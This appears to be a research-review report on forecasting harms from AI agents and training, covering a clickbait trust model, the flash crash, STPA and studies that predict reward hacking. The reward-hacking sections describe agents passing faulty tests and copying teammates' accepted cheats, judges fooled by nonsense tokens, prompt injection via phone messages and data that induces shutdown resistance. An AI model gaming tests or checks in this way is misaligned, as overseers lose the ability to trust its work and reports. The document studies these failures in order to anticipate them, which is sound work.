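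They also studied a game in which two agents bid for shares of a resource. In equilibrium both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, but if both bid 0.1 they get the same shares and earn 0.9. The agents learned to bid low. However, the prompt included an explanation of this advantage and an instruction to punish high bids, so their cooperation came partly from the prompt. When instructed only to seek profit in the current round, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. Best response can therefore be a good assumption if agents are instructed to play it. In games with more players, agents that saw only the total of everyone's choices behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed to work out their payoffs.

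The most accurate substitute for game theory so far is to predict from agents' measured choices, without a theory of how they reason. In the server study, Ezaki and colleagues recorded how often agents made each choice in 11 groups, and used those frequencies to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would complete. Across the 34 conditions where choices varied, the predictions were off by an average of 0.06 jobs. This method requires running the actual agents and prompt, and it can fail when the mix of agents changes. In the road study, combining the separately measured responses of warned and unwarned agents gave a prediction that the busier road would carry about 53 percent of drivers when 5 of 20 got the warning, but it carried 64 percent.

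### An early list of failures

Before most of these agents existed, Manheim (2018) tried to list the ways several optimising systems could go wrong together, and described five in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*.

*Accidental steering* happens when several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. Two pricing programs on Amazon had already done this by reacting to each other and raising the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. *Coordination failure* happens when agents with compatible goals clash. It is now the best documented of the five, because the roads, the servers and the release queue all provide examples.

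In *adversarial optimisation*, one agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world. The people who took the empty road similarly benefited from the agents' predictability, though perhaps not deliberately. *Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding an agent false or selective evidence. Manheim cited traders accused of placing fake orders to mislead others. Hahm and colleagues tested a laboratory version by planting hidden instructions in phone messages. Paliskara and colleagues found that more than half of the Claude personal-assistant teams made at least one unsupported claim about a person, according to an AI judge, though there is no evidence that the agents meant to deceive.

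The last is *goal co-option*, in which an opponent takes control of the system another agent runs on and changes what that agent does. None of the experiments on roads, servers or shared budgets produced a clear case. Shutting down another user's jobs comes close, but it does not change the other agent's goal.

The agents in large teams that never acted do not clearly fit Manheim's list, because they did not clash with anyone or exploit anything. Manheim also expected more sophisticated systems to be more likely to trigger the failures he listed. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that compete for a limited resource without knowing its capacity. On the two roads, the evidence was mixed, since reasoning shortened GPT-5.4 mini's trips but lengthened GPT-6 Luna's.

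## How do feedback and delay turn early gains into later losses?

Game theory is mostly about where players end up, but how they get there matters too, because a change that helps at first can do harm later. A video site that switches to clickbait may gain clicks for two months, then lose them for years. *System dynamics* is a method for modelling such delayed effects. Jay Forrester, a professor at MIT, founded the field and applied it first to industrial companies and then to cities.

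### Stocks, flows and loops

A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and a *flow* is the rate at which it grows or shrinks. Viewers' trust in a video site behaves like a stock. It changes gradually, so past decisions continue to affect it. If the site stops showing clickbait today, viewers who have learned to distrust its titles will still distrust them tomorrow.

A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. A *reinforcing loop* amplifies the first change, as when more viewers attract more video makers, whose videos attract more viewers. A *balancing loop* dampens the first change, as when a crowded road puts drivers off and becomes less crowded. The bank's repeated retraining of its default forecast was also a feedback loop.

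Delays make feedback loops hard to manage. Someone in a cold shower turns up the heat, feels no change for ten seconds, turns it up again and gets scalded. This is a balancing loop, but the person overshoots because they are reacting to old information.

Forrester (1971) argued in *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems* that human intuition copes badly with systems that contain many feedback loops, and that government programmes often cause the reverse of what they aim for. In his computer model of a city, replacing the worst slums with good low-cost housing improved conditions slightly at first but made them worse in the long run, though a real city might behave differently. He added in *The Next Great Frontier* that the actions people take to solve a problem are often what causes it. John Sterman uses the term *policy resistance* for cases where a system's reactions defeat an attempt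 to improve it.

### An eight-week trial of clickbait

Suppose viewers' trust in a site starts at 100. Each week it recovers 5 percent of its gap to 100, and if the feed is all clickbait it also loses 10 percent of its level:

next week's trust = trust + 0.05 × (100 − trust) − 0.10 × trust

An honest feed gets one click a week per unit of trust, and a clickbait feed gets two. Both start with 100 units of trust. The honest feed's trust stays at 100, so it gets 100 clicks every week. The clickbait feed gets 200 clicks in the first week, but its trust then drops to 90, so it gets 180 in the second. In the third week its trust is 81.5 and it gets 163 clicks.

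| Week | Trust with clickbait | Clicks that week | Total so far | Honest feed's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 74 | 149 | 692 | 400 |
| 8 | 55 | 109 | 1,180 | 800 |
| 10 | 49 | 98 | 1,381 | 1,000 |
| 26 | 34 | 69 | 2,609 | 2,600 |
| 27 | 34 | 69 | 2,678 | 2,700 |
| 52 | 33 | 67 | 4,355 | 5,200 |

Clickbait first gets fewer clicks than the honest feed in week 10, nine weeks after the switch. Its running total of clicks stays ahead for 26 weeks. Trust settles at about 33, where weekly recovery and weekly loss are both 3.3, and clicks settle near 67.

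A company that compared the two feeds for eight weeks would find that clickbait got 48 percent more clicks, and would probably adopt it. After a year it would have 16 percent fewer clicks than if it had kept the honest feed. Existing studies have run for about as long as this eight-week trial. The experiment on X's feed lasted seven weeks, and Luo and colleagues followed their users for two months.

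An analyst might notice that weekly clicks fell by 20 and then by 17, so the second drop was 0.85 times the first. If the drops keep shrinking at that rate, they will add up to 20/(1 − 0.85), or about 133, and clicks will settle at about 67. Three weeks of perfect data are therefore enough to forecast the outcome. But if the third week's count were recorded as 165 instead of 163, the same calculation would predict that clicks settle at 120, and clickbait would appear to be permanently better. Using all eight weeks would make the forecast less sensitive to such errors.

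If viewers took eight weeks to start losing trust, the trial would show a steady 200 clicks a week, and no amount of care would reveal the coming decline. The running total would not fall behind until week 59.

Returning to honest titles is also difficult. If the site does so after 26 weeks of clickbait, trust is 34, so clicks immediately fall by half, from 69 to 34. The honest feed does not overtake clickbait until its fifteenth week. Over an eight-week trial it gets 358 clicks, while clickbait would have got 543. An eight-week trial therefore favours clickbait both at a site that has never used it and at one it has already damaged. Forrester thought that policies with long-run benefits often make things worse at first.

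The model also shows how policy resistance can arise. In week 10, when clicks fall below 100, the site might switch to even more sensational titles that get three clicks per unit of trust but destroy 20 percent of that trust each week. Clicks would jump from 98 to 146. But by week 16 the site would get 75 clicks, fewer than the 78 it would have had with ordinary clickbait, and in the long run it would get 60 instead of 67. If managers respond to every decline in this way, they create a reinforcing loop in which falling clicks lead to worse titles, which eventually reduce clicks further.

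### How far the answer depends on one number

These numbers are invented, and a real company would not know how fast clickbait destroys trust. The table varies only that rate.

| Trust lost each week | Weekly clicks in the long run | First week below the honest feed | Running total falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 111 | never | never |
| 6% | 91 | week 23 | week 110 |
| 10% | 67 | week 10 | week 27 |
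| 20% | 40 | week 5 | week 11 |

In the long run,

weekly clicks = 100 × clicks per unit of trust × recovery rate / (recovery rate + loss rate)

With two clicks per unit, clickbait does worse in the long run only if trust falls faster than 5 percent a week, the rate at which it recovers. If trust falls more slowly than that, clickbait gets more clicks permanently, although viewers may still be unhappier. If the weekly loss is between 5 and about 25 percent, clickbait does better in the eight-week trial but worse in the long run. Above about 25 percent, trust falls so quickly that clickbait does worse in the trial too.

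The model therefore shows only that a trial can mislead. To forecast the direction, the company needs to know whether the loss is above or below 5 percent. To forecast the timing, it needs a much more precise estimate, since changing the loss from 10 to 6 percent delays the reversal of the running total by a year and a half. The company could estimate the loss by asking a sample of viewers every week how much they trust the titles. It could also keep a small random group on the honest feed for a year and watch whether the gap closes.

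### Five seconds that stopped a crash

Feedback loops between computer programs can unfold in minutes. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, picked out the central feedback loop from the official report by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group's selling program aimed for 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A busy market can usually absorb more sales, but the program's own sales, and the trading they set off, counted towards the volume, so selling more made the program sell faster. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same group had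 previously needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

A small calculation shows what it would take for such a loop to run away. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads other traders to pass it on k more times within the minute. Then

volume = ordinary trading + 0.09 × (1 + k) × previous minute's volume

If the buyers keep the contracts, k is 0 and volume settles 10 percent above normal. If k is 5, volume settles at about 2.2 times normal. If k is above about 10, volume grows without limit. The selling program was therefore fairly harmless on its own, and the danger depended on what other programs did with the contracts.

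*High-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much at any time, quickly passed the contracts on. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their own holdings by only about 2,000. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's description of a "hot potato" effect, in which these firms rapidly sold the same contracts back and forth. The selling program responded to this trading as if the market had plenty of buyers.

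The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in the 13 minutes to 2:45. A safety mechanism at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could place orders but not complete them. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and it rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The fund group had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts before the pause, and it sold the rest as the price recovered. This suggests that the amount for sale would not have caused the crash without other traders' reactions.

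The programs do not seem to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded as prices fell. A 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but worsened it by trading just ahead of slower traders. The trigger is still in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the fund group never placed orders designed to execute immediately, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were designed to do so.

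The economists Huang and Wang anticipated part of this in 2008 with a model in which a sudden large sale could crash a market without any bad news. The traders who normally absorb sales keep too little capacity for a rare surge because it is costly to be always available. Huang and Wang correctly predicted that such a crash was possible, but not when it would happen or how large it would be.

*Multi-Agent Risks* points out that feedback loops also drive military conflicts and ecological disasters, and that flash crashes differ mainly in their speed. When programs act much faster than their human supervisors, nobody has time to step in. The paper suggests that regulators could require automatic pauses in other systems where AI agents interact. Pauses are useful partly because nobody has to identify the loop in advance.

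### Cheating that spreads through a team

AI agents can also create a feedback loop by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. He fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

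Only 7 percent of Luna agents cheated when working alone, but in teams of 4 or 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

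After each round, every agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, labelled accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some of that gap could arise because certain problems tempt all agents to cheat. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in the record and varied how many there were.

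| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The record works as a stock of examples. Each accepted cheat makes further cheating more likely, which adds more cheats to the record. Because a single example produces most of the effect, team size matters a great deal. If each agent independently has a 33 percent chance of cheating in the first round, an agent in a team of 4 has a 70 percent chance of seeing a teammate's cheat in the next round, and an agent in a team of 16 is almost certain to see one. A developer who tested each agent only in isolation would miss this effect.

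Some models resisted cheating, including Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A forecaster therefore needs to measure how a particular model responds before predicting that cheating will spread.

Rejecting cheats helped, but other agents still copied them. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway. When agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. This may be partly because even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Agents also seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning.

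Warnings from honest agents worked much better when the cheat was not labelled as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent if the record labelled it accepted. Vaid concludes that warnings should reach a team before the system accepts any work. This is sensible, but the experiment varied the label, not when the warning arrived.

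He also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and no code was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of agents without one.

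The planted cheat cannot have started all of this cheating, because only six agents could see the planted cheater's code, and 11 percent of a network is about 21 agents, leaving out the planted ones. A possible explanation comes from a separate experiment, in which 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Honest failure can therefore set off cheating, which then spreads.

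Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. In another experiment, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Clearing the conversation between tasks therefore seems to remove most of the increase in cheating.

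### Looking for hazards when every part works

Older safety methods, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to a part that failed. They would find little wrong with the clickbait trial, since the ranking software maximised clicks, the logs recorded them correctly and the company chose the feed that got more clicks. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is instead used to find harmful combinations of parts that each work as intended.

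The analyst first lists the *losses* that would be unacceptable, such as viewers giving up on the site, and then the *hazards*, the states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the feed keeps lowering viewers' trust while the company believes it is doing well. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. At the video site, managers set a target, engineers decide how much weight the ranking gives to clicks, and the software selects videos for viewers. Click counts carry information back up.

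An instruction passed down this chain is a *control action*. The analyst asks whether each one could lead to harm if it were missing, wrong, mistimed or applied for the wrong length of time. The table shows this analysis for the engineers' decision to reduce the weight on clicks, with results estimated using the trust model.

| Problem | What happens | Result in the trust model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody reduces the weight, because clickbait won the trial | 16% fewer clicks over the first year |
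| Wrong | When clicks fall in week 10, engineers increase the weight | Clicks jump to 146, then settle at 60 |
| Mistimed | Engineers wait until the running total falls behind | Trust is already down to 34, and clicks halve when they act |
| Wrong duration | Engineers reduce the weight for eight weeks, see fewer clicks and change it back | Trust recovers only to 56 before it slides again |

The analyst next asks why each of these might happen. Here, the reason is always that the engineers see clicks but not trust. The analyst can turn the hazard into a requirement, for example that the company must measure trust directly before giving all its viewers a new ranking, and must name someone who can reverse the change if trust falls.

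The same questions apply to Vaid's teams. Labelling code as accepted is a control action, and it is wrong whenever the test is faulty. Reversing the label after an audit is the right action, but by then other agents have read the code.

STPA lists things that could go wrong without giving their probabilities, so on its own it supports only claims that a harm is possible. The sizes in the table come from the trust model and depend on its invented numbers. STPA also relies on judgement. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, say that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make the judgements visible so that others can check them. But because the hazards found depend on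 the analyst, a short list of them is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in how AI companies describe their own governance. From published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws, they pieced together a description of a typical leading developer and checked whether every control action had someone to carry it out. Four did not:

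- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting an AI system
- reporting incidents

Risk assessments and quarterly summaries are legally required, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible for them. The documents also named someone who could expand the use of a system but nobody who could scale it back. These findings cover only what companies publish, and companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but an outsider cannot tell whether anyone has the authority to undo a decision that looked good at first.

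### Getting the loops right

All of these analyses depend on the model including the right feedback loops. Without the trust variable, the clickbait model would predict 200 clicks a week forever. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) recounts Forrester's view that modellers should include important variables even if nobody has good numbers for them. Leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is usually a worse guess than a rough estimate.

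Schoenberg and colleagues tested whether AI could draw feedback loops by giving 11 language models 42 tasks. In 24 of the tasks, the model had to turn sentences about made-up nouns, such as "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", into a diagram of causes. The made-up nouns prevented it from relying on what it already knew. The other 18 tasks asked for diagrams explaining the American Revolution or road rage, with instructions about how many variables and loops to include.

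The best model, GPT-4.5, passed 39 of the 42 tasks. GPT-4o found every causal link but often got the sign wrong when a sentence described a decrease, as in "the less X, the fewer Y". On the tasks with instructions, the 11 models failed 66 times in total, and at least 40 of those failures came from drawing too few feedback loops. This mistake is worrying for anyone trying to anticipate delayed harm, because a diagram without loops tends to suggest that early results will continue.

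Today's models are much more capable than those of early 2025, so the scores are out of date. Even better scores would not show that a diagram's causes are the ones at work in the real world, because the tests checked only whether the diagram matched a description or followed instructions. The tests also did not require numbers, which determine which feed wins in the trust model.

A detailed simulation can also make guesses look like knowledge. A 2026 model of AI governance links AI progress, public harm and regulation, and its developers discuss this danger at length. They describe the model as a map of one slice of something too large to specify fully. Whenever a result struck them as implausible, they reconsidered the model's structure. That is a reasonable way to find gaps in one's thinking, but it means that a plausible final result is not independent evidence that the model is right.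 They consider the diagram to be the main product and use the simulated curves mostly to check its consistency.

A smaller model of theirs shows when limits on AI can catch up with a technology whose progress speeds itself up. Suppose capability is 10 units ahead of the limits and grows each year by 20 percent of the gap between them. If the limits grow by 30 percent of the gap, the gap shrinks by a tenth every year, and capability levels off after rising by 20 units. If the limits grow by only 10 percent of the gap, the gap widens by a tenth every year and capability grows exponentially. The starting gap affects only the scale and timing of the curves. Their shape depends on whether the limits respond faster than capability grows, just as the clickbait result depended on whether trust fell faster than it recovered.

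Nobody has measured either rate for real AI governance. The builders had also not yet systematically varied the full model's settings, so they could not say which of its conclusions would hold if they had guessed different values.

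## Can reward hacking be forecast before training starts?

Reward hacking during training is also a feedback loop. When a model happens to try a hack that earns reward, training makes the model more likely to use the hack again, which earns more reward and reinforces the hack further. Researchers can run this loop many times in a laboratory and measure how fast the hacking increases. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used such measurements to predict when hacking would take over in training runs held out from its simulator. The distortion index, by contrast, predicts a direction but not the timing.

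### Why the starting rate is not enough

A *training recipe* consists of the starting model, the *curriculum* (the problems the model sees and their order) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. *Hacking onset* is the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts are reward hacks.

The obvious way to predict when reward hacking will start is to measure how often the model hacks before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a test of this method on a small language model that wrote stories about an ancient forest. Each training run secretly rewarded a different word.

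| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when the run stopped at step 100, so even a very rare hack still spread, though slowly. Besides the starting rate, the scoring of the rest of the task also affected how fast hacking spread. In another experiment, changing only this scoring, while keeping the same prompts and secret word, moved the halfway point from step 38 to step 77. Hacking spread fastest when the visible task was almost impossible, and slowest when the model could still earn more reward by getting better at it.

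Deng and colleagues found that a coding model that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The same starting model reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. Onset varied even between runs of the same recipe, because whether a model tries a hack early is partly luck. Deng and colleagues therefore predict a probability distribution over onset times for each recipe.

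### How the simulator works

These experiments use a training method called *GRPO*, in which the model attempts each problem several times. GRPO reinforces the attempts that score above the average for that problem. A hack that is the only success among 16 attempts gets almost four times the weight of a hack that is one of eight successes, so GRPO reinforces hacks most on problems the model can rarely solve without hacking.

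SimHack imitates the results of this process without simulating the billions of numbers inside the model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else, such as a wrong answer. The starting probabilities come from sampling the real model before training.

At each step, SimHack draws random attempts at the problems the curriculum has scheduled. It then updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch, because a model that learns to hack one problem may start hacking others. The update uses an *offset* for each behaviour, which measures how far training has moved it from its starting point:

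new offset = old offset + multiplicative term × old offset + additive term

The multiplicative term strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already produced, and the additive term can start a new one. Both depend on the attempts in the batch.

Suppose a model initially solves a problem in 20 percent of attempts, hacks it in 5 percent and fails in 75 percent. To get the current probabilities, SimHack multiplies each of the first two figures by e raised to its offset, then rescales all three to total 100 percent. The next table uses invented terms to show one update, after a batch with four correct answers, two hacks and ten failures on this problem.

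| | Correct | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Old offset | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability before the update | 27% | 11% |
| Multiplicative term | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Additive term | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| New offset | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Probability after the update | 28% | 17% |

Both behaviours become more common, but hacking grows much faster. If the batch had happened to contain no hacks, the terms would have been different and hacking might not have grown at all. Small differences like this add up, so SimHack simulates each recipe 100 times to find the range of likely onsets.

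It fits the terms to real *reference runs*, adjusting them until the predicted probabilities match the behaviour recorded at each step. The full version also adjusts for the learning rate and smooths the updates over time.

### Eight new recipes

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Each run contained one of two known loopholes. In one, the model is told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will check its solution but is not shown the function, so it can pass by writing its own easy version. In the other, code earns full reward if it passes the examples printed in the problem, so the model can hard-code those answers.

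For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all using the same recipe and the first loophole. They then predicted onset in the larger model for eight recipes that differed in the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate. Each recipe had ten real runs, none of which had been used to fit SimHack. As a comparison, they estimated onset from five of each recipe's runs and checked both methods against the other five, repeating this for 100 random splits.

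| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all eight recipes in the right order. SimHack can be more accurate than real runs of the recipe it is predicting because the median of five runs is noisy. Comparing that median with the median of five other runs counts the noise twice, while SimHack's error includes it only once.

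Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never took over, and Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset in such runs. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent, and SimHack is more accurate on six of the remaining seven recipes.

A cautious developer may care more about the early end of the range, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. SimHack's estimate of this step was barely better on average than the estimate from the five real runs, which was better on three recipes.

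The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so simulation saves computing time if a developer wants to compare three or more recipes. However, SimHack also requires the larger model's starting probabilities. To estimate these, Deng and colleagues sampled each of 992 problems 1,024 times. That is about a million attempts, roughly the number made in 20 average training runs at the usual 256 per step. Sampling an attempt takes less computing time than training on it, and a smaller sample might be enough, but they don't report how much computing time this step took.

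### Choosing the order of the problems

Once fitted, SimHack can compare many curricula using very little compute. Deng and colleagues designed several orderings by hand that they hoped would delay hacking, and used the simulator to choose the four most promising. They then trained real models on these four and on four ordinary orderings: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last.

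On average, models trained on the selected orderings took 96.6 percent more steps to reach onset than those trained on ordinary ones, or nearly twice as many. Before onset, they also solved problems honestly 4.7 percent more often, in relative terms.

This is good evidence that the order of problems matters and that the chosen orderings work, but weaker evidence for the simulator. Deng and colleagues do not report real runs of the designs they rejected, so the gain might come mostly from their own ideas about ordering. The 96.6 percent gain is also measured against the average of four ordinary orderings. One of these, easiest first, tended to bring hacking on early, so the gain over the best ordinary ordering is smaller. Across all eight orderings, predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. But a forecaster who knew only that hacking would start later under the four designs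 than under the four ordinary orderings, and guessed the order within each group, would score 0.76 on average.

SimHack can also identify the problems from which hacking is most likely to spread. The top-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid, and the model had returned memorised answers for three grid sizes. Deng and colleagues do not report how removing such problems affects the onset of hacking.

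The SimHack paper describes the method as a tool for comparing risks, and reports that its simulated runs do not match real ones exactly in every setting. SimHack can forecast when a known failure will take over, but it needs reference runs from the same environment, with the same pool of problems, and a detector that recognises the hack. If the detector misses a new hack, SimHack counts those attempts as incorrect or honest, so it cannot discover the hack or predict that it will spread.

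### Which loophole will a model find first?

When several loopholes are known, a developer may want to fix the most urgent one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied AI judges that check answers to maths problems. Some of these judges accept nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 known patterns, the researchers calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

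exposure = attempts per step × how often the model produces it × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 attempts per step, a pattern that the model produces 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 6, while one produced 1 percent of the time and accepted 90 percent of the time has an exposure of about 2. The model should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

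Models exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first loophole exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified it in only six of the 12. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs and correctly named the first loophole in nine. They also gave a 90 percent range for when exploitation would begin, and all nine onsets fell inside it. They counted onset from a sustained rise of 5 percentage points, which comes much earlier than the halfway point that SimHack predicts. Six of the nine onsets came well before the middle of the range, so the timing formula may need adjusting.

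Few forecasts in this field have had such a fair test, but the conditions were artificial. The model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 natural responses, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them more often. They also tested only one small model. Fixing the most urgent loophole may not delay reward hacking for long. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had originally come first, another replaced it, and onset came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

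### Warning signs during training

Other methods make the forecast after training has begun. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes six runs in which a judge gave extra reward for a planted trick, such as using certain words or praising one's own answer. Hacking tended to start earlier if, during the first 60 steps, answers that used the trick also tended to be good answers. On health questions, it began at step 68 in a run where good answers were about as likely as bad ones to use the trick, and at step 460 in a run where the odds of using it were only 0.57 times as high for good answers as for bad ones. The pattern is promising but still needs testing, because it was found afterwards and in only six runs.

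In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) questioned a coding model during training about a fixed set of hacks, asking whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it and how it worked. By about step 124, some 40 steps before it began hacking regularly, the model showed that it clearly understood all three points for more than 35 percent of the hacks. Among versions of the model that were hacking less than 5 percent of the time, those with high scores on these questions were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores.

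Measuring a model's understanding of hacks can reveal a risk that doesn't show in its behaviour. When the researchers switched to accurate tests, hacking fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the model's understanding of hacks hardly changed. After they brought back the flawed tests, regular hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, tried to estimate hacking rates too low to observe directly. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that pointed towards a hack, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to begin that way. Early in training, the estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low, partly because most early hacks seemed accidental and involved no reasoning about cheating. But the trend in the estimates soon separated all six cases where hacking became common from the ten where it did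 not. The researchers warn that this test was unrealistically easy, because it mostly involved distinguishing models trained on examples of hacking from models trained on other data.

### Predicting other behaviour from training data

Training can also change a model in ways unrelated to a scoring flaw. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these changes without training the model. They averaged the model's internal response to the training examples and added that average to its processing of test questions. The table shows how often one model named each target as its favourite. The training data had been filtered to remove any apparent connection to the targets.

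| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The method correctly predicted the direction for three of the four targets, but the size for only two. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, so these are not clean forecasts.

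People find such changes hard to predict too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,575 generated datasets that look ordinary but give a model an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted the behaviour correctly 63 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50 percent. A leading AI model scored 86 percent. Ye and colleagues had searched for data with surprising effects, so the researchers and the model might both do better on ordinary training data.

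## What cannot be anticipated, and why?

Better measurements would improve many of the forecasts described so far, but they would not reveal a harm that the forecaster's model leaves out. Mathematicians have also proved that, for some questions about programs, no single method can answer every case. Both limits are often narrower than they first appear.

### Variables nobody included

A model's output depends only on the variables in it. The delivery company's routing model had no variable for noise, so it could not predict noise near the school.

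Analysts can still discover that a model is missing something if its predictions fail. If the clickbait model left out trust, for example, they would see clicks drop after the first week and know that a variable was missing, but not which one. But they can discover this only after launch, and only if the missing variable affects something the company measures. Noise outside a school doesn't change fuel bills or delivery times, so the routing model's predictions could all be correct while the harm continues.

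The best response before launch is to ask people outside the project, such as the school, how the plan would affect them. This takes time, and no test can show that the resulting list of effects is complete.

### Two graphs, one set of records

Suppose a site has these records for 1,000 users:

| | Mostly neutral posts | Mostly polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate opinions** | 400 | 200 |
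| **Polarised opinions** | 100 | 300 |

One causal graph that fits the table is posts → opinions, in which a polarising feed leaves 60 percent of its users polarised and a neutral feed leaves 20 percent. Another is opinions → posts, in which 400 users were polarised before they joined, and the recommender gives a polarising feed to three-quarters of them and to a third of the moderates. Both graphs produce the same table. But if the site gave everyone a neutral feed, the number of polarised users would fall from 400 to 200 under the first graph and stay at 400 under the second. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

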